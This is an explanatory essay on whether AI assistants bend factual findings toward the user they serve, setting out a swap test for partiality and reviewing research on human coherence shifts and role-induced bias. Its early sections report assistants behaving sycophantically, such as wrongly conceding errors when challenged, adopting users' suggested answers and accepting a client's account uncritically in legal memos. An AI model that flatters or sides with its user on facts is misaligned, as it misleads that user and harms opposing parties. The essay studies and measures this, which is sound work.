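# Do AI assistants bend the facts toward the side of the person they serve?

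## What does it mean for an assistant to favour its user on a question of fact?

An AI assistant is partial when its judgment of the facts changes because of whom it is serving. Suppose a tenant moves out of a flat, and the landlord keeps £600 of her deposit to pay for a stained carpet. She tells an AI assistant that the stain was there on the day she moved in and that she has a photograph, though it is blurred, and asks who is right. The same evening, the landlord asks the same assistant who is right. He says that the carpet was clean when the tenancy began, that the check-in inventory lists it as "good", and that the tenant kept a dog. If the assistant tells each of them that they are right, one answer must be wrong, because the stain either predates the tenancy or it does not. It is harder to tell whether the assistant took sides, because it read two different stories.

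An AI assistant runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it is given. AI companies then train the model further on conversations in which it supplies one participant's lines. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, calls that participant the "assistant". The person who types in the questions is the user. Often a business, such as a letting agency, puts the assistant on its website and gives it standing instructions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls such a business an operator (OpenAI's nearest word is "developer").

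A principal is the person or body an assistant acts for. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's rules, lists Anthropic, operators and users as principals. The principal that matters is usually the user, but in the letting agency's chat window it may be the agency, which has its own stake in the deposit. People who aren't principals, such as the landlord in the tenant's conversation, can still have interests that count. When Claude negotiates for someone, Askell and colleagues want it to be honest and considerate toward the other party without representing that party's interests.

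### Four behaviours that look alike

An assistant can please the tenant in four ways. It can flatter her on her clear summary and her patience. It can agree with a belief she has stated, such as that a landlord who misses a deadline forfeits the whole deposit, when the local law has no such rule. It can be partial, which means favouring her interest in a factual finding, for example by giving the blurred photograph more weight when she asks than when the landlord does. Or it can argue her case because she asked it to, in a letter that opens with the photograph and leaves out the dog.

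A user's beliefs usually match her interests, so the two are easy to confuse. But if the tenant writes, guiltily, that her dog must have made the stain, an assistant that just agrees with her works against her interest, while one that favours her interest will find reasons to doubt the confession. A tenant who uploads the documents without comment has stated no belief to agree with, but she still has £600 at stake.

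Researchers already distinguish flattery from agreement. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) defines agreement by whether a model adopts the user's position, and praise by how highly it rates the position or the person. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts repeating a false claim as sycophantic only if the model answers a neutral version of the question correctly, which excludes cases where the model simply doesn't know the answer. These distinctions matter in practice because, as *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) argues, two models with the same overall score may be failing for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not work for the other.

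*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) widened the term "sycophancy" to cover excessive protection of the user's "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. Its benchmark, ELEPHANT, scores replies for emotional validation, among other things. *FIGS* (2026) objects that this kind of scoring counts warmth toward sycophancy. The objection is sound for questions of fact, because an assistant can tell the tenant that losing £600 is miserable and still find that she is responsible for the stain.

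An assistant that argues a case on request makes no mistake about the facts, provided everyone can tell that it is arguing for one side. The worry is that arguing for a user may also bias the assistant's own judgement of the facts. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests legal consultation using 461 Chinese and American court cases. Legal annotators wrote up each case twice, once as the client believes it happened and once as the court found it, and in the average case the two versions conflict on about 69% of the facts. Each of 26 models interviewed a simulated client, who answered from the client's version, and then wrote a legal memo. In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the annotated facts but handled only 10% of them correctly against the court's version. It had followed the client's theory of underpaid wages without first checking whether any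 contract or policy promised the bonus. The model could have been favouring its client, or it could have been too ready to believe what it was told. Because each case has only one client, the test doesn't show whether the model would have accepted the employer's account just as readily.

Early research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user at the expense of accuracy, was mostly about stated beliefs. In 2021 Cotra, quoted in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), described sycophants as people who do whatever makes you happy in the short term. In 2022 Perez and colleagues asked models survey questions on politics, philosophy and language research after a user had revealed his or her own views. *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports the main results of that study: larger models repeated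 the user's views more, and training on human feedback did not reduce the habit. The 2023 paper also tested questions with a right answer. Its models rejected the claim that 1 + 1 = 956446, but tended to accept it once a self-described professor of mathematics had endorsed it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) ran four tests on five assistants from 2023. In these tests, users asked for comments on a text they liked or disliked, challenged correct answers with "Are you sure?", suggested wrong answers, and credited poems to the wrong poet. When challenged, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions. The feedback test comes closest to measuring partiality, because in some versions the user claimed to have written the text, and so had a stake in it more than an opinion about it. The assistants then commented more warmly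 on the same mathematical solution or poem, but no opposing party stood to lose by it.

### The swap test

To isolate partiality, an experimenter gives the assistant the same dispute twice, first with party A as the user and then with party B, and compares the findings. Models do not always answer the same question the same way, so each version needs many runs. Partiality is then a difference between two probabilities:

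Partiality = P(finding for A when A is the user) − P(finding for A when B is the user)

Suppose an assistant finds for the tenant in 70 of 100 runs when the tenant is the user, and in 45 of 100 runs when the landlord is the user. Its partiality is 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25. Zero would mean that the user's identity makes no difference to how often each side wins, and a negative figure would mean that the assistant leans against its user.

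If the assistant must choose one side, the result is the same whichever party the experimenter calls A. Counting the same runs from the landlord's side gives 0.55 − 0.30, which is again 0.25. The two counts can differ if the assistant may also answer "impossible to say". Suppose that in 100 runs where the tenant asks, the assistant sides with her in 60, with the landlord in 20 and with neither in 20. In 100 runs where the landlord asks, it sides with the tenant in 45, with the landlord in 40 and with neither in 15. The tenant's count is then 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15 and the landlord's is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20, so a careful study reports both. If the assistant estimates the tenant's chance of success instead of naming a winner, the average estimate replaces the probability. An average of 65% when the tenant asks and 50% when the landlord does is a partiality of 15 points.

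Partiality can be measured without knowing the true answer. An assistant that finds for the tenant every time, whoever asks, scores zero even if she is lying about the carpet and every finding is wrong. But a partial assistant must make some errors. For a yes-or-no fact, its error rate averaged over the two versions is at least half its partiality, whichever answer is true. In the first example, that minimum is 12.5%. The assistant there errs in 30% of the tenant's runs and 55% of the landlord's if the tenant is right, and in 70% and 45% if she is wrong.

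The direction of changes also matters, because counting every verdict that changes between versions would capture inconsistency as well as bias. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that four models contradicted their own moral verdicts 4% to 13% of the time, while 24.3% of verdicts flipped after a shift in point of view. The formula correctly cancels out flips that go both ways equally often.

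### Why a changed answer need not be bias

Several studies of two-sided conflicts, like the opening example of the tenant and the landlord, give the assistant a different story from each side. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, used pairs of posts modelled on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one post, a 15-year-old is angry at a mother who left to get drinks at a sports bar without making dinner. In the other, a parent asks about "a much-needed night with my coworkers". The researchers score a model as morally sycophantic if it clears both writers, reasoning that this requires inconsistent judgments. The two verdicts do clash when read together, but a judge who saw only one post at a time could clear each writer in good faith, because "much-needed" is, or at least appears to be, information that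 the teenager did not supply.

What a user reports is evidence, and a neutral judge ought to move on it. Bayes' rule gives the amount. Let X be the proposition that the stain predates the tenancy, and E the tenant's report that it does:

P(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) ÷ [P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not-X) × P(not-X)]

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the judge starts at 50%. A tenant in her position would make this report 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false, since sincere people also misremember. The judge's new estimate is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. A second judge also starts at 50% but hears only the landlord, whose report that the carpet was clean is just as reliable. That judge ends at 25%. Their estimates differ by 50 points, though neither judge has favoured anyone. If either judge hears both reports, and the two parties err independently,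 the reports cancel out and the estimate returns to 50%, no matter who is asking.

The strength of a report as evidence depends on how much more likely someone is to make it if it is true than if it is false. If a tenant would blame the previous occupant for a stain whether or not it was true, a sensible judge would give the claim no weight. An admission from the tenant would be strong evidence, because few people confess to a £600 stain they did not make.

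Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, first label the user's claim with categories such as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable. They count agreement as a failure only where the claim called for correction or challenge. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, define the fault as giving a user's bare assertion more weight than the support available at the time justifies, even if the claim later turns out to be true. In their experiments, a claim from an apparently credible outside source swayed four 2026 models far more often than the user's own belief did, though the user's belief swayed them somewhat more than a neutral stranger's.

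Ignoring the user therefore doesn't solve the problem. Shapira and colleagues also tested models on questions where half the suggested answers were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a credible source, Opus adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet, so much of Opus's apparent independence from the user was resistance to suggestions in general.

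One way to separate evidence from favour is to keep an opinion the same and change who holds it. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) ask a model for a probability with no opinion in the prompt, with an unnamed third party predicting the outcome, and with the user predicting it. If the probability shifts more when the prediction is the user's, they attribute the extra shift to sycophancy. Their tasks included forecasting how a conversation would end and judging whether an action was moral, where a user has no inside knowledge and the extra shift is hard to defend. The tenant, however, lived with the carpet, so her word about its condition deserves more weight than a stranger's.

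A fair test using a dispute puts everything into one file: both accounts in the third person, the photograph, the inventory and the details about the dog. Only one line changes, from "I am the tenant" to "I am the landlord". That change gives the assistant no reason to revise its view of the facts unless it can tell whether people with strong cases or people with weak ones seek advice more often. People with strong cases may be likelier to ask, but people with weak cases have reason to ask as well.

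Ben Natan and Tsur (2026), in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, come close to this ideal with bets on facts that have nothing to do with who is betting. For example, the user bets that the Nile is the longest river in the world, a friend bets on the Amazon, and the model must name the winner. The experimenters swap who holds which answer. They also reverse the order of the two claims, which proved necessary because the models leaned toward whichever answer came last. There were 100 questions with four versions of each, and each model judged every version 50 times, for a total of 20,000 bets. The user is right in half of them, so an even-handed model should name the user as winner half the time. Any excess over half equals half the partiality in the formula above.

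They also ran the bets between two friends of the user to show how the verdicts fall when the user has no stake, which the swap alone cannot show. Suppose the assistant found for the tenant 60% of the time when given a neutral account of the carpet dispute. In our invented figures, it found for her 70% of the time when she was the user and 45% when the landlord was. It would then be shifting its verdicts 10 percentage points toward the tenant when she is the user and 15 toward the landlord when he is.

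## How does a preferred conclusion change the way people read evidence?

As people come to favour a conclusion, they rate the evidence for it as stronger and the evidence against it as weaker. Suppose a landlord and tenant are disputing a deposit over a stained carpet, and a neighbour with no stake in it reads the whole file. At first she rates the tenant's blurred photograph and the landlord's inventory about equally. By the time she has settled on the tenant's side, the photograph looks clear enough to her and she suspects that whoever wrote the inventory never looked at the floor, though she has seen no new evidence. Psychologists call this change a coherence shift, because her ratings now fit her conclusion and each other. They call the process behind it coherence-based reasoning, in which people draw a conclusion from the evidence while the conclusion they are moving toward changes how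 they rate that evidence.

Many formal theories of judgement do not allow for that second influence. Read, Snow and Simon (2003) point out in *Constraint Satisfaction Processes in Social Reasoning* that in these theories, including the usual Bayesian models, each piece of evidence has a value of its own and the judge only combines the values. On that view, the neighbour could decide for the tenant without thinking any less of the inventory.

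A coherence shift differs slightly from motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants as well as by the evidence. The neighbour can shift without wanting the tenant to win, because a stray opinion or a single strong document can tip her toward one side just as a wish can.

### The Quest case

Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, gave students at the University of California, Los Angeles, a fictional libel case. Quest, a software company, was in financial trouble when Jack Smith, a dissatisfied shareholder, posted a gloomy message about it on an investors' bulletin board. The share price collapsed, Quest went bankrupt, and it sued him. The two sides disagreed on six points:

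- whether the message was well founded
- whether the message or bad management sank the company
- whether Smith acted from spite or to protect other investors
- whether he broke a company rule about notifying management first
- whether the law should regulate speech on the Internet
- whether the Internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it does not

Before the students heard of Quest, they rated the same issues on a scale from −5 to +5 in unrelated stories about other people and companies. Then they read the case, gave a verdict, and rated the issues again as arguments made by Quest and Smith. Holyoak and Simon turned each set of ratings into one score for agreement with Quest.

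The 48 students in the main analysis split 26 to 22 in Quest's favour. In the first round of ratings, the future Quest supporters had averaged 0.37 and the future Smith supporters −0.20, a difference that was not statistically significant. After the verdict the averages were 1.42 and −1.56, so the gap had grown from about 0.6 to 3. All six ratings moved toward the verdict. Of the 21 correlations among the ratings and the verdict, only 2 were significantly positive at first, but 20 were afterwards. Students had initially found both the newspaper comparison and the telephone comparison mildly plausible. By the end, those who accepted one mostly rejected the other (a correlation of −.65).

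The case divided the students almost evenly, yet three quarters of them chose one of the top two levels on a five-point confidence scale. One early rating did predict the verdict. Students who later sided with Quest were already more willing than the others to have the law regulate the Internet (1.96 against −1.09). Holyoak and Simon suggest that this opinion may have started the other shifts, at least for some students.

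The students seem to have changed their view of the arguments before deciding the case, rather than afterwards to justify their decision. Holyoak and Simon told some of them to delay their decision until another judge had ruled in a related case, and meanwhile to state a leaning and rate the arguments. Among those who kept to their leaning, nearly all of the shift had already happened by then. Because stating a leaning may itself feel like deciding, Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001), in *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, had half of a new group rate the arguments before anyone asked which way they leaned. Ratings shifted during the delay in this experiment too. In two further experiments, they shifted among students who at that stage had only been asked either to memorise the case or to understand it. It seems that just trying to make sense of a dispute is enough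 to start tilting people's view of the evidence toward one side.

### How far the shift spreads

In another experiment, Holyoak and Simon changed only one fact. Half of 64 students read that Smith had a record of constructive criticism, and the other half read that he had a record of harming and libelling companies. Only 28% of the first group decided for Quest, compared with 78% of the second. Some difference was to be expected, because a man's record bears on his motives, but the students' ratings of the other points also changed. The two groups' ratings were close at the start, at 0.01 and −0.27, but ended at −0.71 and 0.93.

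When each rating was analyzed separately, the groups' final ratings differed significantly on whether the message was true, whether it caused the collapse and whether Smith broke the rule. The differences on regulating speech and on the newspaper comparison were in the same direction but weren't significant. So the most striking version of the claim, that a defendant's shady past makes the Internet seem more like a newspaper, depends on the overall pattern and not on a clear result for that argument.

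The same students next judged a dispute over staff bonuses at an Internet company. This case included the newspaper and telephone comparisons again and added a question about whether the staff or a new computer system deserved the credit for the profits. Smith's character made no significant difference to the verdicts, but it slightly affected the ratings of who deserved the credit, a question unrelated to Smith. In a statistical model of the whole chain, from Smith's record through six links to that rating, a change of one standard deviation at the start produced a detectable change of 0.04 at the end, far too small to affect anyone's bonus.

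Simon, Snow and Read (2004), in *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, asked whether the shifts depend on which way a case leans. Using another complicated legal case, they varied the strength of the evidence in Study 1 and the standard of proof in Study 2. Both changes altered how many participants decided each way, but the pattern of the shifts stayed the same. The second result is more informative because a rule about how sure a juror must be is not evidence of what the defendant did. Study 3 found similar shifts among people with different attitudes. When participants changed their preferred decision, their reading of the facts changed to match.

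Beliefs about the world in general can shift too. Read and colleagues presented a murder case to 334 people online, and 36% voted to convict. Ratings of the evidence diverged between those who voted to convict and those who voted to acquit. So, to a lesser degree, did their general beliefs, such as how accurately people identify someone they have seen once or twice before. In a companion study, 183 people judged whether a couple would stay together. Their ratings of the facts shifted, but their general beliefs did not. To try to make some participants think harder, the researchers told them that the task would reveal their social intelligence, but their ratings shifted just as much as everyone else's.

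### A death in the family and a reason to convict

In most of these cases, an opinion or a piece of evidence first pushed people toward a conclusion. *The Coherence Effect* (Simon, Stenstrom and Read, 2015) tested whether feelings and wishes could do the same. In Studies 3 and 4, participants played a university official who had to decide whether a student, Debbie Miller, had copied from notes in a closed-book exam. The evidence was ambiguous. An invigilator working her first day saw Debbie crouching over her papers, which Debbie blamed on an old back injury. A fellow student claimed to have seen her copying, but her professor trusted her and thought some classmates envied her.

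In Study 3, half the participants also read that a driver, probably drunk, had killed Debbie's younger brother four months earlier. The researchers told everyone to be fair and objective. The analysis included 394 people. Among those who read about the brother's death, 29.8% decided that Debbie had cheated, compared with 48.1% of the others. Their average estimate of the likelihood that she had cheated was 38%, compared with 51%. They also interpreted the evidence more in her favor. On a scale from −5 to +5, they agreed less with inferences pointing to guilt, such as that she crouched because she was hiding something (−2.23 versus −1.74), and more with inferences pointing to innocence (0.84 versus 0.06).

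The drop in guilty findings is probably smaller than those percentages suggest. The researchers left out 47 people who had read about the brother, nearly all because they said that a tragedy makes a student more likely to cheat. Of those 47, 61.7% had found Debbie guilty. Nobody in the other half answered that question, so nobody there was excluded for holding the same view. Including the 47 raises the guilty rate among those who knew of the death to about 36% and cuts the difference from 18 percentage points to 12. The researchers report that most of their results hold with the 47 included, but the change in the guilt-related inferences is no longer significant.

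Study 4 tested the effect of a wish more directly. Before seeing the evidence, some of the 423 participants in the analysis read that the university had been overzealous and had hurt innocent students. Others read that cheats had been benefiting at honest students' expense and damaging the university's reputation. A neutral group read a mixture. The first two accounts were meant to make people want to correct whichever wrong they had read about.

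| Average response | Told of overzealous university | Neutral | Told of prospering cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided she cheated | 38.7% | 43.2% | 59.4% |
| Likelihood she cheated (0 to 100) | 44.6 | 48.9 | 57.9 |
| Inferences pointing to guilt (−5 to +5) | −1.44 | −1.27 | −0.90 |
| Inferences pointing to innocence (−5 to +5) | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Anger toward her (1 to 7) | 2.17 | 2.35 | 2.83 |
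| Sympathy for her (1 to 7) | 3.95 | 3.93 | 3.74 |
| Liking for her (1 to 11) | 6.74 | 6.75 | 6.40 |

The story about overzealous officials failed to create a motive. People who read it were no keener than the neutral group to see Debbie win, and none of their ratings differed significantly from that group's. The story about cheats did create a motive. Its readers wanted the university to win more than the other two groups did, and they were angrier with Debbie. Their ratings of the facts differed significantly from those of the group told about overzealous officials, but not from those of the neutral group, and their estimate of her likely guilt was only marginally higher than the neutral group's (p = .06). Sympathy and liking did not differ significantly between any of the groups, and neither did fear or sadness, which the researchers had expected not to change. The study therefore gives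 fair evidence that a motive changes verdicts and weaker evidence that it changes how people read each fact. The researchers also did not appoint anyone to represent a side.

### How a small push tips the whole network

Mid-twentieth-century psychologists thought that people adjust their beliefs to keep them consistent. Simon and Holyoak (2002) recount in *Structural Dynamics of Cognition* that the early theories never produced a general account of how this happens. Constraint-satisfaction networks gave the idea a working mechanism.

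In such a network, each belief is a node with an activation between −1 (firmly rejected) and +1 (firmly accepted). Positive links join beliefs that support each other, and negative links join beliefs that conflict. Influence runs both ways along a link, so a piece of evidence raises the activation of the conclusion it supports, and the conclusion also raises the activation of the evidence. The network updates all its nodes repeatedly until their activations stop changing.

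Glöckner, Betsch and Schindler (2008), in *Coherence Shifts in Probabilistic Inference Tasks*, print the updating rule, which comes from a 1981 model of how people recognise letters and words. (Their own experiments found coherence shifts in how far people trusted familiar weather forecasts, so the effect is not peculiar to legal disputes.) First, add up what a node receives from its neighbours:

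input = sum of (link weight × neighbour's activation)

Then update the node:

new activation = old × (1 − decay) + input × (1 − old), if the input is zero or positive

new activation = old × (1 − decay) + input × (old + 1), if the input is negative

The decay term moves every belief back toward zero unless something sustains it. The last bracket in each line shrinks the step as a node nears its maximum or minimum value.

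A network of four nodes with invented starting values can illustrate the carpet dispute. Two nodes are conclusions, "the stain is old" and "the tenant made the stain", and two are evidence, "the photograph is good" and "the inventory is reliable". The link weights, taken from Simon, Stenstrom and Read, are +0.1 between each piece of evidence and the conclusion it supports, and −0.18 between the two conclusions and between the two pieces of evidence. The decay is 0.05, as in Holyoak and Simon's simulation. The neighbour starts out trusting the photograph and the inventory equally, at 0.20 each. The two sides differ only in her slight lean of 0.10 toward the stain being old, perhaps because she likes the tenant.

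In the first round the photograph receives 0.1 × 0.10 from the conclusion it supports and −0.18 × 0.20 from the inventory, a total of −0.026. Its new activation is 0.20 × 0.95 − 0.026 × 1.20, or about 0.16. The inventory gets the same −0.036 from its rival but no help from its own conclusion, which stands at zero, so it drops a little further, to 0.15. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Round | Photograph is good | Inventory is reliable | Stain is old | Tenant made the stain |
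|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 0.18 | −0.13 | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| 20 | 0.59 | −0.58 | 0.61 | −0.60 |
| Settled | 0.82 | −0.82 | 0.82 | −0.82 |

Little seems to change in the first few rounds, and the neighbour's trust in both pieces of evidence even falls slightly. But each small advantage leads to another, and she ends up firmly trusting the photograph and firmly rejecting the inventory, which she had trusted just as much at the start. If she had leaned toward the landlord by 0.10 instead, she would have ended up firmly trusting the inventory and firmly rejecting the photograph. With no lean at all, the two sides would have stayed level and every number would have fallen gradually to zero.

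The network that Simon, Stenstrom and Read built for Study 3 was larger, and its results were less extreme because a permanent source of activation kept supporting the facts on both sides. With the brother's death included, "did not cheat" settled at 0.72 and "cheated" at 0.45, while the facts suggesting innocence settled at 0.55 and those suggesting guilt at 0.47. For eight measures, including the likelihood of guilt, the two sets of facts, anger and sympathy, the researchers then correlated the change that the death caused in participants with the change it caused in the simulation. The correlation was .68 for Study 3 and .86 for Study 4.

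These figures are modest support. With only eight pairs of numbers, .68 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, about .71. The researchers also drew the links themselves, which built in the direction of most changes from the start. Still, the simulation shows that a simple mechanism can produce the kind of pattern they saw without any deliberate choice to be unfair.

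The mechanism is appealing partly because it applies so broadly. Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, complain that researchers explain biases by many separate causes. Those who blame memory, for example, may mean skewed retrieval, noisy processing, misjudged memory strength or limited working memory. The 2015 paper had already offered coherence-based reasoning as a common framework for the effects of facts, wishes and emotions. According to the same paper, however, the theory cannot be used to predict which beliefs a given person will link together. The 47 people left out of Study 3 felt more sympathy for Debbie than the others who had read about her brother, but convicted her twice as often.

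### Could the shifts be reasonable?

A sensible person should revise her view of one piece of evidence in light of another. Suppose that 60% of inventory clerks are careful and record a stain whenever there is one, while the rest write "good" without looking, and that there is a 50% chance the stain was there before the tenant moved in. After reading "good" in the inventory, the neighbour should think there is a 43% chance that the clerk was careful (0.30 ÷ 0.70). If she then sees a dated video showing the stain on the day the tenant moved in, that chance falls to zero, because a careful clerk would have recorded the stain.

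This objection weakens some of the evidence. In Study 2 of the 2015 paper, an eyewitness in a murder case was either "absolutely certain" or "not certain at all". The certain witness raised convictions from 34.6% to 60.9%, and also led participants to find the other evidence against the defendant stronger and the evidence for him weaker. All of this evidence bears on whether the defendant did it, so a confident witness does give some reason to doubt his alibi, although Simon, Stenstrom and Read describe the pieces of evidence as independent of each other. Similarly, Smith's history of libel is a reason to doubt what he says about his message.

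Holyoak and Simon tested that last possibility by fitting three statistical models in which Smith's record directly affected his credibility on several points. All three matched the data worse than a model in which his record directly affected only the judgement of his motive and influenced the other judgements through the verdict. The death of Debbie's brother is a better reply, because it has no evident bearing on whether a proctor's first day made her overeager, or on why Debbie crouched, yet participants still read those facts more kindly. Study 4 is less useful here because its stories about the university were arguably evidence. If officials have been accusing innocent students, another accusation is weaker evidence of guilt, and if cheating has been succeeding, more students may be doing it.

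Reasonable inference also doesn't easily explain the confidence. The neighbour can reasonably trust the clerk less because of the video, but she can't then count the clerk's carelessness as another reason to believe the video. Links that run both ways allow this double counting, which would explain how three quarters of a group that split 26 to 22 over the same pages could feel so sure. Some of the movement in these experiments is probably sound reasoning, but the part that Study 3 isolates is not. That part amounts to less than one point on an eleven-point scale, though it was still enough to change a fair number of verdicts.

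### What this means for jurors

A juror's confidence, then, is a poor guide to the strength of the case. Simon (2004), in *A Third View of the Black Box*, argues that the process makes the facts seem to support the chosen verdict more strongly than they do, and that trial rules based on a mistaken picture of how people think lead to systematic errors. A juror may believe she has five separate reasons to convict when three of them look convincing largely because of the other two. If the confident eyewitness turns out to be mistaken, striking the testimony may not be enough, because it may already have made the fingerprint evidence seem stronger. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Modeling the incoherence of coherence based reasoning* (2016) describes the process as a rolling form of confirmation bias, in which jurors judge the early evidence fairly well but go wrong as they grow more confident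 of one outcome.

The volunteers in these experiments read alone for an hour or less, without fellow jurors to argue with, so the size of the effect may differ in a real trial. Asking jurors whether their verdict had affected how they saw the evidence probably wouldn't settle the matter, because people can misremember what they first thought. Students in Holyoak and Simon's third experiment tried to recall their first ratings of the issues about half an hour after making them. Smith's supporters remembered an average of −0.81 when it had actually been −0.34, and Quest's supporters remembered 0.16 when it had been −0.10. Students' current views were the best predictor of the ratings they remembered.

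## Do human advocates come to believe their own side?

People who represent one side of a dispute tend to sincerely believe that it has the better case, even when they were assigned that side by chance. Psychologists call this shift in belief role-induced bias. If the neighbour in the carpet dispute drew the landlord's name from a hat and wrote his letter for him, she would probably become a little surer that the tenant owed the £600.

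Practising lawyers make predictions that lean toward their own clients, but this doesn't establish that advocates come to believe their own side. As Spamann (2020) points out in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, lawyers also choose which side to work for, and some may have taken the client because the case looked strong. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning sides at random. Two groups read the same file, one on each side, and the difference between their findings is the partiality. This is the human counterpart of the swap test, with two groups because nobody can read the same file twice with a fresh mind.

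### Investigators told to be fair

*Role-Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2012) describes an experiment on roles, Study 4 in Simon, Snow and Read (2004). Participants played a law student working for a retired judge who arbitrates labour disputes. They believed that the judge had already reached a decision, which they did not know, and that they would later help to draft the opinion. After reading the evidence, they gave their own verdicts. Their assigned roles significantly biased those verdicts, and their ratings of the evidence shifted to match.

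In 2008 Simon, Stenstrom and Read tested for the same effect in people whose job was to find out what happened. Participants investigated suspected cheating at a university, some for the university and others for the student, and all were told to be fair and objective. According to Engel and Glöckner, the two groups' verdicts still differed by 17 percentage points. The investigators also wanted their own side to win. The story about overzealous officials had failed to create that kind of wish in the Debbie Miller experiments. In a follow-up study, participants who wanted more strongly to win were more biased.

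### Paying for the right answer

If people lean toward their side because they think the role demands it, they should stop once the role is over and they have a reason to be accurate. Engel and Glöckner tested this with 149 students in Bonn. Each student played an intern for the prosecution or the defence at the trial of Hans H., whose employer accused him of taking €5,200 from the office safe. The evidence pointed both ways. A technician was "at least 95%" certain he saw Hans hurrying out of the accounts office at about 7:15 pm, a minute after someone opened the safe, and the next day Hans paid off a bank loan of €4,870. But a manager met Hans at 8 pm, already in different clothes, at a school 45 to 50 minutes away.

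The interns' work as advocates ended once they had spent 20 minutes outlining a speech for their side. Engel and Glöckner then offered them €5 for correctly predicting how real judges had decided the case on the same evidence, so favouring their old side could only hurt their chance of earning the money. Three of the four judges consulted, at a regional court in Oldenburg, would have convicted.

A second experiment raised the prize to €100, paid out in one case in ten. A third offered no money but appealed to loyalty. Its interns learned that a plea bargain was possible and that predicting the verdict correctly would best serve their side.

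| | Participants | Predicted a conviction (prosecution / defence) | Average estimate that Hans did it (prosecution / defence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5 for accuracy | 149 | 64% / 50% | 66% / 50% |
| Chance of €100 for accuracy | 92 | 56% / 40% | 65% / 55% |
| Accuracy helps own side | 29 | 46% / 37% | 65% / 49% |

People took the question more seriously when the prize was bigger, spending nearly twice as long on it, but the gap between the predictions did not shrink. In the third experiment, the interns also named settlement terms. Those on the prosecution side demanded at least 70 days' worth of fines on average, while those on the defence side would accept at most 18.

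Each of these results is statistically weak on its own. The first gap is significant only on a one-sided test (p = .039), which looks for a difference in just the predicted direction. The second narrowly misses significance even on that test (p = .07), and the third experiment was tiny. A rough pooling of all three gives a gap of about 14 percentage points with a margin of error of about 12, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

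The interns came to favour their own side mainly by thinking less of the other side's evidence. Before they heard of Hans, they had rated similar evidence in unrelated stories, on a scale from −500 to +500. By the end, the prosecution's interns had lowered their ratings of the evidence in his favour by 125 points, and the defence's had lowered their ratings of the evidence against him by 55. Neither group changed its ratings of its own side's evidence much. The gap between the groups did not come from what they chose to look up while preparing. Once Engel and Glöckner allowed for the changed ratings, the interns' role made no further difference to their predictions. This fits the coherence network, in which favouring a conclusion weakens whatever conflicts with it. However, the interns gave their final ratings after making their predictions, so some may have marked down the evidence to fit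 an answer they had already given.

In the first two experiments, the half of the interns who answered quickly showed the bias and the half who answered slowly did not. Answering slowly may not have prevented the bias, though. Nobody told the slow interns to take their time, and people without a bias may take longer because they find a close case harder to call.

### Forty minutes as counsel

Engel and Glöckner's participants were non-lawyers judging facts. Law students spend years learning that a legal question can have respectable arguments on both sides, which might protect them from coming to believe their own. Spamann tested this with a class exercise. Between 2016 and 2019, 391 students at two leading American law schools argued *United States v. Newman*, an insider-trading case, before an imaginary Supreme Court. In each group of three, one student argued for the petitioner (the government,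 which had lost in the court below), one argued for the respondent (Newman, a fund manager) and one acted as a justice. In most terms they had 15 to 30 minutes to read the materials and ten minutes to argue. They then predicted the winner in an anonymous survey.

Half of the petitioner's counsel predicted a win for the petitioner, compared with a fifth of the respondent's counsel and 40% of the justices, who had argued for neither side. The gap between the two sets of counsel was 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of 11. It was no larger in the one term when students learned their roles five days ahead (29 points), so most of the bias seems to arise almost at once. Spamann notes that a gap of this size would appear even if 70% of the students were unaffected.

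In the last two terms, half the students first saw a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as "a neutral, sober observer". The gap was 26 points among students who saw the reminder and 31 points among those who did not, across all the in-class terms. That difference is too small to count as an effect. However, only 51 of the students who saw the reminder had acted as counsel, and the margin of error on their 26-point gap is plus or minus 26 points, so the reminder could have removed most of the bias without the experiment detecting it. Students who saw the reminder were also more likely overall to predict a win for the petitioner (42% compared with 24%). Spamann tentatively suggests that it pushed students toward treating the case as evenly balanced.

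A more demanding exercise may work better. Spamann cites a 1997 experiment in which Babcock and colleagues asked people to write down the weaknesses of their own case, and the bias disappeared. But those people were not lawyers and were not judging a question of law.

### Taking a side before saying a word

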